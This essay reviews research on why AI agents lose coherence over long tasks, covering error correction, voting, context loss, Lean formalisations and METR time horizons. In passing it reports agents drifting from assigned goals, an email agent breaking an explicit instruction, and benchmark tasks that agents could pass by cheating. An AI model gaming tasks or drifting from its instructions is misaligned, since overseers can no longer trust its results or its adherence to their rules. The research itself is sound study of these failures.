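An agent that can correct its mistakes may last much longer than its error rate suggests. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those mistakes before they do any harm, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. Correcting mistakes raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, and its half-life from 69 steps to 693.

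*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents mostly fall short at correcting mistakes. In the three kinds of work it studied, agents failed on long tasks because they rarely noticed or reversed an early mistake, not because they made more mistakes than on short tasks. The Vending-Bench runs fit this account, because several agents misread a delivery date and only some recovered.

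Correction is much easier when something outside the model detects mistakes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the example of Lean, which can reject an invalid step so the model can try again. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported has 17 million lines of Lean. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. With a checker, a bad line takes some time and computing power to fix but doesn't ruin the proof.

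A shop has few checks of this kind. No program rejected Mona's order of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and an agent can't take back an email promising someone a discount.

### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

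The first models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so the models' accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

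This decline might have come from the growing length of the text or from the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial conversation histories with different shares of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length explained some of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

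Larger models, with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained mistakes.

Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models trained to reason first kept stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, which may also explain the stability. Removing the earlier turns helped the models that didn't reason, which supports this second explanation. Telling those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

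Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If no mistakes were corrected along the way, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 9,750 steps. These models are now old, but they all write one token after another, so their results already show that the error rate can fall this far without a new way of producing text.

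Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial, and an agent in a shop faces a far wider choice of actions. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one of online shopping. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that run on small models, which tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail. Deleting the failed command from the context window may stop the repetition, but it also removes the information about what went wrong.

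Reasoning may not protect agents equally well in messier work. o3-mini reasons before answering, but it still derailed in its worst Vending-Bench run. An agent running a business can't work out each turn afresh the way Qwen3 did, because it needs to know what it has already ordered and promised.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how correcting errors can extend the length of task a model can complete. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least $2^{20} - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve it with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number rose.

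Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves. For each one, they gave a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The program around it requested the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded replies that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system made all of the more than one million moves correctly.

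The calculation behind the vote resembles a gambling problem in which two players compete until one is $k$ points ahead. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Replies of normal length were wrong roughly one time in a thousand. At that rate, a single copy answering once per move would have about a 1 in $10^{456}$ chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer for each move to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead would raise it to 99.9%.

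Voting after every move was essential. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only a little when models voted on the total of a long sum, after each attempt had already had many chances to go wrong.

The method also requires that the correct answer be more common than any wrong one, and that different attempts make different mistakes. The second condition held well for the puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. The condition may not hold as well for agents running a business. Many of the Vending-Bench runs went wrong through the same misreading of a delivery date, and ten copies of a model that shared the misreading would have voted for the wrong answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that, for agents that are right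 80% of the time, between 21% and 90% of a single agent's errors would remain however many agents voted, depending on how closely their errors were linked.

The experiment therefore shows that a process built from error-prone models need not break down within a few hundred steps. It is much weaker evidence that a model can stay coherent over a long period. The researchers supplied the strategy and chose how to divide the task. No copy of the model had to remember anything, because the program carried the position of the disks from one move to the next.

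### Whether errors become more random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail tend to fail in the same way each time. They divided errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a shop needs 100 cartons of milk. If an agent orders 120 in every run, its error is entirely bias. An agent that orders 80 in half its runs and 120 in the other half is right on average, so its error is entirely variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

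The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random as those of smaller models or more so, although this trend was noisy.

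Models also reason for longer on harder questions. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that grouping questions by length can't establish the study's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a greater share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate on average. That makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that lengthening an attempt makes its errors more random, because a model may write more when it has already taken an unusual approach.

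*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects that the study's technical meaning of incoherence differs from the ordinary one. This matters for premise 2. An agent that forgets its attendance policy in the third week of every run has lost coherence, but the mistake would count as bias. An agent that sells books in one run and tea in the next, and manages both shops sensibly, would have high variance without any loss of coherence. The large differences between Vending-Bench runs could likewise reflect either lost coherence or different sensible choices, and someone would have to read the records to tell which.

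Error-incoherence can also rise while a model improves. If the bias part of the model's error falls from 50 to 5 and the variance part falls from 50 to 20, its total error falls by three quarters, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

Random errors are in some ways easier to fix than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini divided the variance by the number of answers, so four answers left a quarter of it, while the bias stayed the same. Letting models reason for longer also made most of them slightly more consistent. But the researchers point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent can't return to the starting point and try again.

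### Whether there is a limit in principle

If the chance of a fatal, uncorrected mistake never falls below some fixed amount above zero per step, the formula $p^n$ proves that the chance of success approaches zero as the number of steps grows. This is equally true of people, companies and ordinary computers. But the half-life, the number of steps after which the chance of success has fallen to half, could be 69 or 69 billion, so the formula alone can't establish whether a system will last long enough to run a shop for a year.

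LeCun's conclusion also requires that no way of using an autoregressive model can make uncorrected mistakes rare enough. The million-step experiment shows this is false for at least one kind of task. Meyerson and colleagues also show that the lead required in each vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If a model is right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a lead of four votes would be enough for a billion steps.

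LeCun could reply that voting, checkers and training in reasoning amount to the "major redesign" he called for in the lecture. His argument would then hold, but it would be much less relevant to current agents, many of which already reason before acting and use tools to check their work.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a maximum reliability, which depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output the available information can remove. If a customer asks only for "something nice", nobody can be sure of choosing well. More information would remove some of this uncertainty, but the rest comes from the ambiguity of the task. A human shopkeeper faces the same limit, so it isn't evidence of a defect specific to language models. Majumdar also argues that producing text token by token lowers the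 maximum further, by an amount that varies with the task. That limit would be specific to these models, but it would support the objection only if it were large for the jobs in question.

Voting and checking work well when someone can divide a job into small steps, detect a wrong one and undo it. The objection is more defensible for work where this is often impossible, such as managing a shop. A bad decision there may look reasonable for months, and some decisions are irreversible. An agent doing such work has to notice its own mistakes, and the arithmetic doesn't show how often it will.

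## Whether the failures come from the model or from the system around it

An agent can notice a mistake only if the model's context window contains some evidence of it. The harness controls much of what the window contains by selecting which past events, notes and warnings to include at each step. If agents lose coherence mainly because their harnesses leave out information they need, premise 3 is wrong to attribute the failures to the model, and a better harness could fix the problem without a better model.

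### What an agent loses when the context window fills

If a context window holds 200,000 tokens and each action with its result takes up 2,000, the window fills after 100 actions. An agent might take that many in a morning, and the harness then has to make room for more.

The harness can drop the oldest text. This needs no judgement, but early text often contains facts that the rest of the job depends on. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent working on a file system learned early on who owned which files, then lost this information when the harness cut the start of the session.

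The harness can also have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, which keeps the outline but loses detail. Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) described how the coding agent Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimisation after summarising a session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

An agent that summarises its own summaries loses more facts each time. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries and a 0.6% chance of surviving a hundred. A good summary always keeps the obviously important facts, so the facts most at risk are those that look trivial when the model writes it. In the library example, a remark in May that the new building's lift is out of order may not matter until the van arrives in August.

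Notes kept outside the context window can last word for word for months, but the agent has to write down the right things and remember to look for them. Luna did not remember to look for its attendance policy. A search can also return too little. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that worked with hundreds of database tables and retrieved only part of the description of how they were organised.

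The harness starts these processes, but the model usually writes the summary, chooses what to note and decides when to search. When an agent loses information this way, the failure often comes from both the model and the harness.

### Information that stays in view and goes unused

A larger context window would prevent some of these losses, but only if the model uses what is in it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and padded them with irrelevant text. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant facts perfectly, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the text got longer. It fell even when the padding was blank space. Those models are old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows that retrieving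 a fact and using it are separate abilities.

Agents also fail to use information that is in their context window. Wang and colleagues cite an email agent whose initial instructions told it never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine internal email, it answered a polite outside enquiry, although the instruction was still in its context window. The same failure may help explain why a larger memory made GPT-4o mini worse at running a vending machine.

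Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for a gradual version of this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave each agent a goal in its opening instructions, then exposed it to pressure towards competing goals. The steadiest agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But every model drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the context got longer. An agent that has spent weeks buying cheap stock for one purpose might keep buying it after the purpose has changed, because its context is full of such purchases.

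In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), the newer agents often copied the drift they found in a weaker agent's record. A harness can help by removing such a record, just as removing earlier turns helped models that made more errors after seeing their own mistakes. But the harness would need a way to tell which parts of the record were bad. The tendency to follow a bad record instead of an explicit instruction comes from the model.

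### What the failure counts can show

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure how failures change as tasks get longer. They used more than 700 tasks and lengthened them by inserting steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as an extra permission check, or by joining separate tasks into one job. In one joined task, a robot stacking cubes also had to line up spheres without knocking the cubes over.

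As tasks got longer, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. If the risk of failure at each step were constant, the largest drops would come at the beginning. This suggests that the risk grew as the tasks got longer, although the added steps may simply have been harder.

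Wang and colleagues then attributed 72.5% of the failures to the process of carrying out the task, which covers misreading the surroundings or the instructions, planning badly and building on earlier errors. They attributed the other 27.5% to the agent's design, which covers running out of memory, forgetting constraints and making false assumptions.

These figures don't separate the model's failures from the harness's, because the categories weren't divided that way. Forgetting a constraint counts as a design failure even when the constraint was in the model's context the whole time, and missing an error message counts as a process failure even though a harness that stopped the agent after every failed command could have caught it.

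The labels are also uncertain. A language model assigned them, and its agreement with a human expert on 40 failed runs was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two human experts who separately labelled 40 failed runs scored only 0.61, so even people who know the categories well often disagree about why a run failed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix the main problems. They recommend harnesses that check plans during a task and repeatedly restate earlier constraints. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test such a harness, so their counts can't show how many failures it would have prevented.

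### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Patel thought that the main fault was more fundamental than memory. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A language model starts every session with the abilities it had after training. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written instructions to the next student, who has also never played.

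Patel found that models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad until he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. By the end of the session, the model had lost this understanding of his style. Summaries might preserve enough for software, which is largely text, but he doubted they could preserve what an experienced video editor knows. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

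If Patel is right, some lapses that look like forgetting are failures to learn. Luna's repeated confusion of an electrical cover with a loose coaster fits this account, since a person would have learned to recognise the cover after one or two explanations. A harness could store a note about the cover, but not the skill, gained through practice, of recognising what belongs on a shop floor.

But the argument explains lost skill better than lost coherence. Most of the clear losses of coherence in the shops and simulations involved short facts that an agent could have written down in full, such as an attendance rule or a promise to a customer. A new shop assistant has learned almost nothing about the job by the first afternoon but can still remember what they promised someone that morning.

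Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the argument in a reply to Patel's essay. He thought that models were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from a few examples, but that these were differences of degree and were shrinking. He thought agents failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, including plain confusion. Another commenter, who had helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028 at 50%, expecting automated AI research to speed up the necessary work.

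Patel (2025) kept to his view in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that training models on many tasks with checkable answers would make little sense if AI companies were close to a system that learned like a person.

Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics had impressed him, and he thought AI research resembled mathematics in the ways that mattered. AI researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, and many advances come from persistence and from connecting known ideas.

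In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models lack basic learning abilities, and remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expected automated research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expected that progress to produce more general systems. He therefore still thinks the fault is in the models, but expects it to last for less time.

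### How agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

Long projects that agents have finished are the best evidence against premise 3. In one, agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean so that a computer could check it. People expected this to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents completed the translation in August 2026 after 11 days, and that it runs to 13 million lines.

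The first attempts failed much as someone raising the objection would expect. The agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University, and that effort succeeded. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final code, excluding automatically generated text.

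DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the central idea of Prove2Me as a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Each statement has its own card. Suppose an agent wants to prove statement A and sees that it would follow from B and C. The agent writes a proof of A that assumes B and C, and Lean checks it. B and C become open cards, which other agents can prove in the same way. Once every card beneath A has been proved, A is proved too. Any agent can see from the tree what remains to be done, so no agent has to remember the whole plan.

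The finished tree had 29,511 theorems, averaging about 440 lines of Lean each, so most agents worked on fairly small pieces, though some were much larger. One agent wrote a single proof of 7,300 lines, finishing in just over two hours a step that the agents had expected to take weeks. It succeeded largely because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part in another form. The agent was able to use this earlier work either through its own context or through the platform's records.

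Lean can reject an invalid proof, but it can't identify a false statement before an agent tries to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents usually checked one another's statements before starting work on them. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had tried to prove the lemma. Two days earlier, the agents had found a false statement in another branch, corrected it, and proved the whole branch within three hours.

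People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other Lean code and no mathematics. They sometimes encouraged the agents or suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. Prove2Me had checked each card separately, so after the run they rechecked all the proofs outside the platform and then ran two independent checking programs.

The agents also relied on earlier human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, used Lean's main library of mathematics, and adapted 106 files from two human-led projects. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

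The finished proof also shows that the agents sometimes failed to keep track of one another's work. By Claude's later count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This was a failure to connect related actions, like Mona's scattered orders for the café. The duplication wasted computing time and made the code hard to maintain, but did not make any theorem false.

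### The classification of finite simple groups

People were more involved in the second project, which formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean version, which is 43.1 million lines long.

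The agents started from an initial blueprint as well as the literature. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues include the blueprint they gave the agents in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, which credits 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the work comprised 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

The agents still had to deal with problems the plan had not anticipated. The translation exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a key claim had a counterexample. According to 虎嗅网, Axiom repaired the argument with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using a new theorem that built on Solomon's 1976 work. The project therefore kept to its goal after part of its plan failed, but with expert help.

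A team led from Tsinghua University had already formalised part of the classification with a system called FormaTheoria, which provides useful evidence about summaries. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the system's longest single run lasted 9.17 days and compressed its context hundreds of times. That is roughly once an hour, or more. If every compression had carried the same risk of losing an essential fact, the run would probably have failed.

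FormaTheoria reduced this risk by keeping a map of the proof outside the context window. In the map, the system divided large goals into smaller ones, passed successful results up to the larger goals, and recorded failed approaches so it would not repeat them. When it found something doubtful in the literature, it stopped and referred it to a person. The result suggests that an agent can stay coherent through many summaries of its context if the harness keeps the essential information elsewhere, at least when it is clear what is essential.

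### Whether to credit the model or the whole system

A critic can accept these results and still say that the coherence did not come from the model. Lean caught invalid steps, the tree of cards stored the plan, and people set the goal and sometimes the approach. Without the tree, the Fermat agents lost track of the project. Success with this support doesn't show that the model could stay coherent without it.

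Defenders of the agents can reply that people complete long projects with the same kinds of help. After Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. He needed about a year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to repair it. Few people would conclude that the proof was not his. If people may use notes, colleagues and reviewers, it seems arbitrary to judge a model without them, so any capability tier should apply to the whole system.

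The comparison with Wiles works well for checking work but less well for organising it. Wiles kept his project going after the gap appeared and decided what to try next. In Anthropic's account, the agents lost track and people moved them to a better platform. A team of mathematicians would probably have held a meeting and listed what was left to prove. Anthropic does not say whether the agents in the failed attempts were free to reorganise their own work, so the contrast only suggests that they were worse at organising themselves.

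The model also deserves more credit when an aid stores and checks its decisions than when the aid makes them. In the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment, the model only had to choose single moves. Prove2Me left much more to the agents, which wrote the intermediate statements, chose what to prove next and abandoned approaches that failed. Axiom's blueprint falls between the two. The Fermat agents seem to deserve a good deal of the credit for that project's coherence, even though they needed the tree to maintain it.

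If the tier is given to the whole system, including its tools, that system is harder to call general. Prove2Me does work for other theorems. Anthropic researchers used it with three ordinary Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. But neither Prove2Me nor Lean can be used to run a café. The system that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem would therefore be extremely capable but narrow, and a Claude model with Luna's tools would be a different system with a much worse record.

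A defender can't credit one general system with the best results of both unless that system can choose or build suitable tools when it starts a new job. People do this routinely. A shopkeeper who keeps forgetting deliveries can buy a wall calendar without needing someone else to redesign how the shop is run.

### One model in two harnesses

The dispute is easier to test when researchers change only the harness. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues did this in *SWE-agent* (2024), using GPT-4 Turbo and 300 problems from real software projects. The model solved 11% of the problems with an ordinary command line, and 18% with a harness that was designed for the model and had better tools for searching, reading and editing files.

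Some of the gain came from checking the model's edits and limiting how much history it saw. When the researchers removed a check that rejected edits with broken syntax, the success rate fell from 18% to 15%. It also fell to 15% when they showed the model its full history instead of only its five latest results in full. Newer models in YC-Bench also did worse with a long history.

In these comparisons, a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's success by more than half, which is evidence that failure does not always reflect a fixed limit in the model. But the model still failed on 82% of the problems, so there is also evidence against blaming the harness for everything. Both the model and the tasks are poor guides to a year of running a shop, however. The Fermat project is much closer to a long agentic task and had a far larger change in outcome, but it was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic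 does not say whether it kept the number of agents, the budget and the exact model the same when it changed the platform.

Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem how much of the ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. There may be no single answer. Suppose a weak model succeeds on 5% of long tasks in a poor harness and 10% in a good one, while a strong model succeeds on 20% and 60%. The good harness adds 5 percentage points for the weak model and 40 for the strong one, so its share of the total improvement from 5% to 60% depends on which model we use to measure its effect.

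Premise 3 can avoid this problem if it is narrowed to the claim that the model would still lose coherence in any harness that did not make its decisions for it. The evidence for that claim is mixed. A reminder from the harness might have prevented Luna's failure, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rule in YC-Bench while the rule was in its context.

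## How task horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

Even if the models are to blame for losing coherence, the argument also depends on Premise 4, that they are not improving so quickly that the problem will soon disappear. The main evidence on this comes from METR, the research organisation whose data Ord and Zhao used to study agents' risk of failure. Since March 2025 METR has published a chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, has risen from a few minutes for GPT-4 to about a working week for the best models of late 2026.

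### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task has written instructions and a result that a program can check. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, gives implementing a function and training a classifier as examples.

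METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

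METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes any faults in the set-up. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in the main suite, with limited time and tokens, and each attempt either passes or fails.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

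$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable agent, and a higher $\beta$ means its chances fall faster as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's passes and failures.

Suppose an agent attempts 25 tasks, five at each of five lengths. With six attempts per task, it makes 30 attempts at each length.

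| Time the task takes a person | Attempts passed, out of 30 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 24 | 4 to 1 |
| 32 minutes | 20 | 2 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 15 | 1 to 1 |
| 128 minutes | 10 | 1 to 2 |
| 256 minutes | 6 | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, so a curve with $\alpha = 4.16$ and $\beta = 0.69$ fits these results exactly. The agent's 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 16 minutes, the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Ord's half-life model would have put the 80% horizon at about 21 minutes, because it fixes the ratio between the two horizons in advance, while METR's curve takes the ratio from the results.

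The curve is still quite rigid because only two numbers determine its shape. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at long tasks. Suppose the agent in the table now passes 12 of the 30 attempts at the longest tasks instead of 6, and does exactly as well as before on the rest. Refitting the curve raises its 50% horizon from 64 to 83 minutes but lowers its 80% horizon from 16 to 11. The 80% horizon falls because the curve flattens to fit the new successes, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks.

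### What the horizon leaves out

A horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can keep running. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in three hours. Conversely, Luna's months running a shop don't give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a horizon of months.

Agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they have less to look up. This makes horizons harder to use as evidence about coherence. If a new model completes an eight-hour task that an older one failed, it may have kept track of a longer series of decisions, or it may have needed fewer of them.

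Adding unrelated work to a task also doesn't increase its measured length. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The objection is about this kind of dependence between steps. Answering a year's customer emails might involve very little of it, however long it took.

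At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds on about half of its attempts, but it succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. If every attempt had been an independent draw at the fitted probability, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Many failures therefore depend on something about the particular task, and trying again doesn't help.

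The human times come from people new to the project, such as freelance contractors. An employee who already knows the code would usually be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace eight hours of that employee's work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields. In some fields, human time may be a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study of video understanding, in which the time a task took people was only weakly related to whether AI systems could do it.

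### How the growth rate has changed

In its original paper, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the results much better than a straight line.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing or an agent could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

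| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Growth seems to have been faster in recent years, since the doubling time shortens in both columns as the older models drop out. But the choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed because METR reused the oldest models' original scores instead of retesting them.

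METR changed its testing software at the same time, which might have distorted the comparison. To check, it ran three models on the enlarged suite with both the old and the new software, and the horizons were almost the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, for example, was 56 minutes with one and 57 with the other. Some differences were larger on the original suite, such as 122 and 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these were well within the margin of error.

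### Running out of hard tasks

The margin of error has widened as the models have improved.

| Model | 50% horizon on the enlarged suite | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
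| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra thought that prediction was much too low, although the new estimate was too noisy to take literally because there are few very long tasks, people have guessed the length of many of them, and the strongest models pass most of the suite.

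When an agent passes almost every task, the suite provides little information about where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40%, which would bring it from 12 hours to about seven. The model had done very well on one set of public tasks, but its scores there seemed legitimate, so the drop is no reason to prefer the lower figure.

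In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Some researchers now exclude models above that limit when they calculate a trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, excludes them on the grounds that this is METR's own rule.

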